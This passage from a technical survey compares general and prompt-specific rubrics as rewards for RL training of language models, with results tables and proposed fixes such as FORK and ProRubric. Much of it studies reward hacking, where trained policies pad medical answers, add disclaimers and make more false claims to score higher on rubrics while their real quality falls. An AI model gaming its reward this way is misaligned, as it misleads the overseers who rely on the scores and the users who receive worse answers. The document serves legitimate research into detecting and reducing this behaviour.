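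The two studies differ in policy, judge and training questions, and neither team repeated its comparison of general and specific rubrics with only one of these changed. The results therefore can't be attributed to a single cause.

### Instructions, peer reviews and research plans

The comparison by Viswanathan and colleagues looks more favorable to specific rubrics. They used the same 72-billion-parameter judge to label pairs of answers in several ways, then trained the policy on each set of labels with DPO. For the general rubric, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on each of UltraFeedback's four principles, and the answer with the higher average counted as better. InFoBench and FollowBench, like IFEval, test how well a model follows detailed instructions.

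| Labels used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a rubric | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| UltraFeedback principles | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

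Training on checklists scored higher than training on UltraFeedback's principles on every measure except length-corrected AlpacaEval. Training on the principles lowered the IFEval score by 2.7 points, even though one of them is instruction following. Adding "follows the instructions" to a general rubric may therefore not be enough to match prompt-specific rubrics on tests like IFEval.

The two sets of labels also differed in ways other than specificity. Averaging 25 ratings per checklist item separates similar answers better than a single rating from 1 to 5. The checklists also had the programs and the universal requirement, which is a general criterion. On FollowBench's stricter measure, where an answer must meet every constraint, checklists scored 75.3% and UltraFeedback 72.6%. Without the programs, the checklists scored 73.8%, losing more than half of their lead.

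How the checklists were written also mattered. When the model wrote them from the instruction alone, without seeing flawed answers, the trained policy scored 72.8% on the same measure, about the same as UltraFeedback. It kept its advantage on InFoBench, where it scored 84.3%. UltraFeedback is only one general rubric, and another, which Xie and colleagues learned from 70 comparisons, roughly matched checklists on Arena-Hard.

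The peer-review experiment shows even more clearly how much the choice of general rubric matters. *ActReview* trains a policy on two tasks, identifying a weakness in a paper and suggesting how to fix it. The fixed rubric scores every output from 0 to 5 on technical accuracy, depth, overall quality and two dimensions that depend on the task. GPT-5.4 wrote each specific rubric from several of the policy's own attempts and two reference outputs. Each rubric contains weighted requirements for one weakness and hard constraints that reduce the reward to zero if an output breaks them.

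| Reward used in training (overall score) | Identifying weaknesses | Suggesting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Direct rating by the judge | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Specific rubrics | 69.3 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric barely improved the model over no reinforcement learning on one task and made it worse on the other. The direct rating was also a general reward, since it used the same dimensions for every paper, but it beat the fixed rubric by 4.4 and 7.7 points. The specific rubrics beat the direct rating by 4.2 and 4.7 points. A developer who had tried only the fixed rubric would have attributed its poor results to using a general reward, even though a different general prompt largely avoids them.

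GPT-5.4 gave these final scores, but it had also helped write the training data, written the specific rubrics and acted as the judge in training. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-5.4's biases would therefore have scored higher. *ActReview* includes human and Claude evaluations that broadly agree with GPT-5.4's, but they compare the finished model with other systems, not the rewards with each other.

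Goel and colleagues found almost no difference between training a model on prompt-specific criteria and training it on general ones. For each research goal, they had ten specific criteria taken from a published paper on that goal. They also had seven general guidelines, such as giving a detailed solution, overlooking no flaws and keeping the cost reasonable. Their full method combines the two. For each specific criterion, the judge lists the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates, and the plan gets credit for that criterion only if the list is empty.

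They then trained with each part of the rubric alone. Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to select the specific criteria but did not grade plans during training, scored each model's plans with the combined rubric. The untrained policy met 12.0% of the criteria. Training on the guidelines alone raised this to 20.9%, on the specific criteria alone to 19.8%, and on both to 29.7%.

That test favours the combined method, because both use the same scoring rules. Goel and colleagues therefore also asked judges to compare plans using the instructions they had written for human experts, without the rubric. The combined policy's plans won 63.4% of comparisons with the guidelines-only policy and 69.1% with the specific-only policy, so the general rubric did slightly better than the specific ones against the combined policy. However, judges found the combined policy's plans more feasible than the guidelines-only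 plans in only 16.2% of comparisons.

This experiment helps test the information explanation. Goel and colleagues had found in an earlier run that showing the judge a reference solution helped a little, so they kept doing it. The judge therefore appears to have had a reference solution even when it used only the general guidelines. With that information available in both conditions, the specific criteria had no advantage.

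*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* uses a more objective measure, how often the agent completes its tasks. Average success was 72.26% with a new rubric for each subtask and 67.77% with one global rubric. The same policy wrote both kinds of rubric and scored its own work, so a more knowledgeable author can't explain the difference. When the much larger model Kimi wrote and applied the rubrics, success was 73.10%, and the difference from 72.26% is within the variation between runs. The 4.5-point loss from using a global rubric is considerably larger than that variation.

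### What these studies measured about reward hacking

A policy's final score doesn't show whether it exploited its reward, because a low score can also mean that the reward taught it little. The DR Tulu paper (Shao et al.) says that several works have shown general rubrics to suffer from reward hacking, and cites *Rubrics as Rewards* as one of them. But the early version of *Rubrics as Rewards* lists the lack of controlled analyses of reward hacking among its limitations. Its comparison shows only that a general rubric trained a weaker policy.

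The ARES comparison has the same limit. Its specific rubrics may have done badly on HealthBench because the policy learned to exploit them, or because what it learned from them didn't transfer. Telling which would require a stronger judge to score the policy's answers to the ARES questions themselves as training progressed. The checklist experiment gave the policy less opportunity to exploit its judge, because the judge labelled all the answers before training began and so couldn't reward new exploits that emerged during training.

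Goel and colleagues come closest to testing both kinds. While training a larger policy on the combined reward, they tracked scores from the training judge and Claude. The training judge's score kept rising, but after about step 120 Claude's no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the training judge may have mistaken for specificity. The training judge also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude rated them as less and less so.

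Human experts agreed with Claude about this weakness when they compared the original model with the trained model at step 100, before the scores separated. They preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 36.4%. The reward included a general guideline on cost and effort, but the judge failed to enforce it.

For the smaller policy, Goel and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best Claude score from each run. Both single-kind runs peaked at step 100, and the combined run peaked at step 200. The single-kind runs could have peaked earlier because the policy started exploiting its reward sooner, or because it had quickly learned everything it could from that half of the reward. Deciding between these explanations requires the training judge's scores for the same runs. The timing also doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since both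 peaked at the same step.

The more detailed studies of hacking used only rubrics that were at least nominally prompt-specific. Mahmoud and colleagues trained four main policies with identical settings apart from the judge, then checked the verdicts against the unanimous judgement of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This design isolates judge error well. Keeping the judge fixed and varying the rubric instead would provide much of the missing comparison between prompt-specific and general rubrics.

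### A controlled test

Such an experiment would start every run from the same policy and use the same prompts, judge, aggregation and GRPO settings. It would need at least four versions of the reward, to separate specificity from information:

- a general rubric, with no reference answer
- the same general rubric, with the reference answer shown to the judge
- specific rubrics that a model writes from the prompt alone
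- specific rubrics that the same model writes from the prompt and the reference answer

If specificity itself helps, specific rubrics should outperform the general one both with and without the reference answer. If they do better only when their writer has a reference and the general rubric's judge doesn't, the advantage comes from the reference. Adding a judge without a rubric would show whether either kind is better than no rubric, and a combined reward would test Goel and colleagues' result.

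The rubrics should also be about the same length. Four equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only five possible scores, so many answers in a GRPO group will tie. A general rubric with eight or ten criteria would remove most of this disadvantage. The general rubric should be a good one, preferably chosen on separate data, because the two general rewards in *ActReview* performed so differently.

The outcome is harder to measure when the kind of rubric changes than when only the judge does. A ten-point gap between a weak and a strong judge means something different on four broad criteria than on eleven narrow ones, so the gaps can't be compared directly across the two kinds of rubric. The main measure should be independent of both rubrics. Judges without a rubric could compare each policy's answers with the starting policy's answers to the same held-out prompts, and experts could check a sample.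 Counting the words and false claims in the answers would help identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

Testing each policy every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, would be enough to find the peak and measure the decline after it. Their check for slow learning also matters, since a vague general rubric might look safe at step 200 only because it had barely changed the policy. Comparing policies after equal gains in quality, as well as after equal numbers of steps, would help rule this out.

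Strong judges would also grade each policy's answers with the rubric it was trained on, to tell whether any hacking came from judge error or from faults in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues use this method to separate the two.

The experiment would need many more runs than any of these studies had. Yang and colleagues' two runs differed by 3.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, though an estimate from two runs is very rough. With that much variation, the experiment would need about nine runs with each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between them. It would need about four runs with each to detect a five-point difference, which is about the size of the leads on HealthBench. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger judge, and on prompts close to and far from the training data, would test the two most plausible remaining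 explanations for why the HealthBench results disagree.

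## What each kind leaves unscored

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric misses something. *Eat Your Precision* prints two such answers, both from small models trained on prompt-specific rubrics. One correctly calculates the work that a force does on a particle moving around a circle as 2π, but then adds a "verification" step claiming that the force is conservative, which would make the work zero. A rubric that checks only the method and the result deducts nothing for the extra step.

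The other question is whether allergies cause coughing. The model answers it, signs off with "Stay well!" and then starts again three times, recommending the same three antihistamines four times in all. Repetition alone doesn't change the score, but each new paragraph could raise it by meeting a criterion that the answer has missed so far.

### Preferences with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much such gaps matter. To limit judge errors, they used the medical model trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

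The judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, they picked the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The reverse happened on only eight.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table includes ratings of the same two models on HealthBench, which was not in the training data.

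| Rubric-free rating | Medical test prompts, before training | After | HealthBench, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical test prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other score fell, most of all conciseness (−2.91), relevance (−1.10) and factual correctness (−0.85). A better training judge made the drop in the overall rating smaller but didn't prevent it. The rating fell by 2.26 points with a weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in the medical run, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

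The rubric-free judges used a prompt that defines the five qualities in the table and includes an instruction to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This prompt is close to a general rubric, so the reversal is partly a difference between how the same models score with a specific rubric and with a general one.

The wording of such a prompt can greatly change the result. *Eat Your Precision* trained one policy whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, nearly three times the length of the untrained model's. Judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 20.7% of comparisons when given Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, and in 88.6% when given a prompt from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. In that earlier paper, even a policy trained on static human rubrics beat its starting model. Whether rubric training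 makes answers worse overall therefore depends on how heavily the judge weighs padding and errors, though the loss of conciseness is harder to dispute.

### Why rubrics reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding a fault or for being verifiably correct. A model classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics. The criteria covered 500 medical prompts, with about 26 per prompt. The table shows each type's share of the weight and how often answers met it.

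| Type of criterion | Example | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | States why blood becomes diluted in pregnancy | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style | Uses language a layperson can follow | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a doctor first | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
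| Mention of a topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence-based** | | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility rules | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Verified correctness | Contains no incorrect medical statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| **All absence-based** | | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

They argue that the imbalance arises because people and models can list what a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer might mislead, ramble or overstate. Even criteria meant to catch mistakes can end up requiring more content. For example, the "pitfall" in the bicarbonate rubric penalizes an answer for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection.

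Presence-based criteria account for almost all of the 13.5-point increase in the total score. The largest gain was on disclaimers, which a policy can add to any medical answer without knowing anything about the case. Specific claims, which made up half the weight, improved much less.

Answers met the verified-correctness criteria slightly more often after training, even though the rubric-free judges rated them less factually accurate. The yes/no format may explain this, because one false statement is enough to fail "contains no incorrect medical statements", and further false statements don't lower the score on that criterion.

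Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training to see how this growth related to the rubric. Comparing within prompts matters because hard prompts produce both low scores and many errors, which can hide the effect of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their prompt tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Absence-based criteria had no relationship with length.

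So the policy apparently made more false claims because it made more claims overall, at the same error rate. The rubric-free scale for factual correctness counts errors rather than their share of all claims, so the rating can fall just because answers get longer. If this is the main cause, keeping answers short should also remove many of the false claims.

The HealthBench results fit the same explanation. HealthBench's physicians put 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. Answers grew by a factor of 1.7 on the HealthBench prompts, compared with 2.8 on the RubricHub prompts, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02. The reversal occurred on 33% of the HealthBench prompts without ties, compared with 70% for RubricHub. But the policy had trained on RubricHub's criteria, not HealthBench's, which would narrow the gap between the two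 kinds of judge even if the balance of criteria made no difference.

The HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while the overall rating given without a rubric fell. So a higher HealthBench score in the direct comparisons of general and specific rubrics doesn't rule out padding or additional errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is all correlational. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation: adding up points lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

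In a small experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their prompt-specific rubrics, and the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models have trouble predicting a policy's mistakes, so the pitfall criteria they write penalize few mistakes that matter. HealthBench could also have missed a benefit from these criteria because it emphasizes what a response includes.

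### Whether a general rubric closes the gap

Gunjal and colleagues blame their general rubric's weaker results in training on its breadth, saying that it misses both the prompt's requirements and the mistakes that are common on that prompt. A general rubric nominally has few gaps in coverage. In this one, correctness and concision, the two qualities that suffered most from padding, make up half the weight of the four criteria, and the requirement for a full answer covers nearly everything else.

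A general rubric also leaves the judge to find the errors. The panel that detected the decline in factual correctness was made up of frontier models, which are expensive to run on every training answer. *Eat Your Precision* compared five cheaper judges with a majority vote of three frontier models on 40 answers. The cheaper judges' correlations with that vote ranged from 0.35 to 0.70 on whether each sentence was factually correct.

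The paper tests several ways of adding general criteria to prompt-specific ones, but it doesn't train a policy on a general rubric alone. It uses the same starting model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues, with a different training judge. GPT-5.4 made the final assessments below, using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt to judge preferences.

| Reward used in training | Preferred to untrained model (%) | Rubric coverage (%) | Sentences both necessary and correct (%) | Average length (characters) |
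|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 |
| Specific rubrics | 3.1 | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 |
| Same, absence-based criteria weighted more | 8.5 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 |
| Same, plus two general criteria | 4.3 | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 |
| Same, plus online criteria | 10.6 | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 |
| Overall comparison with the untrained model's answer | 65.4 | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 |
| Specific rubrics and general criteria for each sentence | 44.0 | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 |
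| FORK | 68.0 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 |

Mahmoud and colleagues proposed reweighting, new negative criteria and online updates as remedies. None of the three versions tested here had much effect. Raising the weights on absence-based criteria barely shortened the answers, which suggests that low weights were not the whole problem.

The failure of the two general criteria is more surprising, because they cover the unscored faults. One requires every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other requires every claim to be correct. But an 8,000-character answer will probably fail both, as will the others in its GRPO group, so removing one redundant paragraph wouldn't increase its reward.

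FORK, the paper's own method, replaces these all-or-nothing verdicts with a score for the share of the answer that is worth keeping:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, the judge identifies the sentences responsible. They share one credit equally, so if four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter.
3. The judge sets a threshold for that answer. Sentences whose total credit reaches it count as necessary.
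4. The judge separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.

Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall, R, is the ordinary rubric score. With equal emphasis on the two, the reward is their harmonic mean:

r = 2PR / (P + R)

Answer B in the bicarbonate example has a recall of 1.0. If half its sentences were padding or false, its reward would drop to 0.67, while the brief and correct Answer C would keep its reward of 1.0.

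FORK's answers were less than half as long as those from training on specific rubrics alone, and they kept most of the gain in coverage. They scored 4.81 for factual correctness on the seven-point scale, close to the untrained model's 4.90, while specific rubrics alone scored 3.77. The version that applied general criteria to each sentence also did well, winning 44.0% of comparisons, while the version that added the same two concerns as yes/no items won 4.3%. General criteria can therefore reduce padding and errors, but how the judge applies them and how the code combines the scores seem to matter more than naming the faults.

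The overall comparison comes closest to testing a general reward. The judge compared the policy's answer with the untrained model's and picked the better one based on rubric coverage, correctness and necessity together. Training on this comparison removed most of the padding, but rubric coverage was 27.5%, about eight points lower than with specific rubrics alone. Because the judge had access to the specific rubric, a purely general reward would probably reduce coverage further.

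FORK uses the prompt-specific rubric to define what is necessary. If a response makes a useful point that the rubric's writer didn't think of, such as the comment on the limewater test, the point counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) multiplies the prompt-specific reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three general scores, for relevance, coherence and concision. Even an answer padded enough to score 0 for concision keeps half its reward under this factor. A separate cap limits the reward when the answer's claims lack support.

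### Telling excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its answers meet everything in the rubric, and those answers differ only in ways the rubric leaves out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that this is where reward hacking begins. They analyse training that maximizes a reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point. A smaller β means that training optimizes the reward more strongly.

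Suppose each answer's true quality is its percentile among the answers the starting model would give, and the training reward has the same spread but may put answers in the wrong order. If f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u, the trained policy's average quality is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The exponential determines how much each part of the ranking matters. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the top tenth of rewards from 15% to 63% of the total weight and leaves the bottom half with less than 1%. Under strong optimization, a reward that ranks the worst 40% of answers backwards still leads to the best answer, but one that ranks the best 40% backwards leads to an answer at the 60th percentile.

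In the model, the training reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. The model can't represent a rubric that gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score, which is the kind of gap Mahmoud and colleagues found. It does explain why a rubric that works early in training can fail later.

To make rubrics better at telling the best answers apart, Zhang and colleagues first have GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt alone. They use it to score a pool of answers from other models, then give GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers and ask it to revise the rubric to distinguish them. As they repeat this, the answers they compare get better.

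In one example, two answers about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 adds a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer meets it. With this and other changes, the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on five versions of the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 leading models. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better, counting ties as wrong.

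| Rubrics (%) | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
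| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Revising the rubrics by comparing better answers mainly improved their accuracy on strong answers, and the policies trained on them improved too, as the theory predicts. But even the best rubrics identified the better of two strong answers less than half the time. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with one pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised with four diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

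GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the comparison answers. The HealthBench gains are more independent, though that benchmark also favours presence-based criteria. The judge was instructed to ignore length, so the win rates provide little evidence about padding.

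The revisions may even widen the imbalance between the two types of criteria. Both criteria that separated the blood clot answers reward extra content, one for mentioning imaging and the other for naming more nerves the clot might affect. In the health rubrics, 16.7% of the revisions required more explicit statements, while 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions. Penalties came slightly more often from good pairs than from great ones, probably because the best answers have fewer faults to notice. The instructions for writing rubrics also exclude "the response must be accurate" as too vague, which rules out a general check on facts.

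## How points are added up

The training code has to turn the verdicts into one number, usually by taking a weighted sum. This step can make the reward favor the worse answer even when every criterion is sound and every verdict is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that long prompt-specific checklists are exploitable more because of this sum than because of the content of their criteria. An answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones, which the paper calls compensation.

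Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has eight criteria worth ten points in total. One hard criterion, worth three points, requires the answer to say correctly when this baby needs urgent care. The other seven are easy and worth one point each. Three also concern urgency (asking the baby's age, naming a warning sign, mentioning emergency services), and four concern home care (fluids, rest, light clothing, taking the temperature).

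A short answer that gets the urgent-care decision right and meets the three related criteria scores 6 out of 10. A long answer that gets the decision wrong but meets all seven easy criteria scores 7, so training makes the long answer more likely. Raising the hard criterion's weight from three to five would put the short answer ahead, but each easy criterion added to the rubric would shrink that lead. The model also learns to earn the easy points first, because a small model often mentions fluids by chance but seldom makes a clinical decision it has not learned to make.

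### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. Let q_i be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. (For a fault with a negative weight, complying means avoiding the fault.) The score s_k and weight W_k of group k, and the reward, are

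s_k = Π q_i, W_k = Σ |w_i|, r = (Σ W_k s_k) / (Σ W_k)

where the product and the sum of |w_i| run over the criteria in the group. In the fever example, the urgency group is worth six points and the home-care group four. The short answer still scores 0.6, and the long answer drops from 0.7 to 0.4 because its three easy urgency points no longer count.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving on a single criterion. Let p_i be the probability that the policy meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward rises with p_i at the fixed rate w_i / Σw. Under grouping, if the criteria are independent, the rate is

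∂E[r]/∂p_i = (W_k / Σ W) · Π p_j

with the product over the other criteria in the same group. Say the policy meets each easy urgency criterion 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. The sum pays at a rate of 0.1 for an easy criterion and 0.3 for the hard one. Grouping pays about 0.10 and 0.44. If the policy almost never made the right decision, the easy criteria in that group would pay almost nothing. The drawback is that a group with several criteria the policy rarely meets pays almost nothing for progress on any of them.

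In practice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph before training, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph, so the code doesn't multiply verdicts. Each paragraph also has a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. The clause is needed because grouping alone can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

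One of the paper's rubrics is for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected examinations and tests (36), and clear communication (20). ProRubric still adds the groups together, and a group's weight depends on how many criteria it contains. An answer that fails to send the patient for urgent care could therefore earn up to 174 of the 233 points.

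### Editing answers before training

To test the incentives without training anything, the team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how far each edit moved the reward, in points out of 100. In the "grouped" column, the criteria keep their original wording, with an instruction that all of them must hold. The last column uses implicit aggregation.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric | One overall score |
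|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

An answer that drops its key recommendation and names one extra item should score about six points higher under the weighted sum. Grouping removes the reward for naming the extra item, and ProRubric penalizes the needless test.

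But none of the rewards penalizes the missing recommendation much. A paraphrase changes the reward by about one point, so under the sum and plain grouping, the effect of deleting the recommendation is hard to distinguish from that of rewording the answer. Under grouping, this is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed many groups, and the deletion can't lower the score of a group that has already failed. Changing the aggregation seems to remove the reward for padding without adding much of a penalty for leaving out the recommendation.

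### The medical experiment

The team then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts with model-written rubrics, using a small model, Doubao-mini, as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the trained models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the team kept out of training. These criteria cover, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in the text. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

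| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
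| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half, a reversal similar to the one Mahmoud and colleagues reported. The policy trained this way answered the HealthBench prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, while the ProRubric policy used 5,277 characters and met both.

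Reweighting the criteria didn't help, even though it tripled the weight of critical ones, removed the weight of duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and asking for one overall score recovered 10.7. Because the wording of the criteria didn't change, this is good evidence that summing the points causes part of the loss. Training an eight-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. Appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score.

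Most of the loss remains. Every policy trained by reinforcement learning ended below the untrained model on the physician criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to trading between groups, which ProRubric still adds together. The run with a single group is evidence against this explanation, because it had no other groups to trade with and its appropriateness was still only 36.9. However, about two thirds of that run's GRPO groups had identical rewards, so it also learned less from each prompt. A more likely cause is that ProRubric also rewards extra material. When the team appended relevant but unrequested content to 35 medical answers, the weighted sum rose by 41.4 points and the ProRubric reward by 48.8.

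The paper also concludes that length was not the cause, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test didn't cover answers of the original length. Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model gave the best compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5 and answers averaging 4,900 characters. With the same penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, and the answers stayed above 12,000 characters.

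All these scores come from models. On a set of answers that physicians had also graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades agreed with the physicians' almost as well as the physicians' grades agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, on a measure where 1 is perfect). The measured drop in appropriateness under the weighted sum still depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek and 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna gave the weighted sum 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and plain grouping 22.4. The weighted sum scores worse than these alternatives with every judge, but which alternative scores best varies by judge.

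DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna also disagree on whether ProRubric improved the model. Without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answer in 33% of the pairs where it had a clear preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare subjects, the team scored answers in every subject on the same four criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the results of repeating the edit test in each subject.

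| Subject | Change under weighted sum | Change under ProRubric | Weighted-sum reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

In dialogue, changing only the aggregation recovered about as much as ProRubric did. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewritten text mattered more there than the grouping. Science criteria require content such as a particular derivation, so an answer can't satisfy them just by naming a term. The policy had to write that content to earn points, and it wrote more than the question needed.

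DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about whether that made the science answers worse. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of them. DeepSeek gave more weight to the added completeness, and GPT-5.6-luna to the added length.

The writing result is harder to explain, because the weighted sum improved the answers. Writing rubrics had roughly 30 criteria per prompt, about as many as the medical ones, while science rubrics averaged 7.5. A rubric can therefore be long without causing a collapse, and a decline can still happen with a short one. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric, since both differ between subjects.

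### Fewer items to trade

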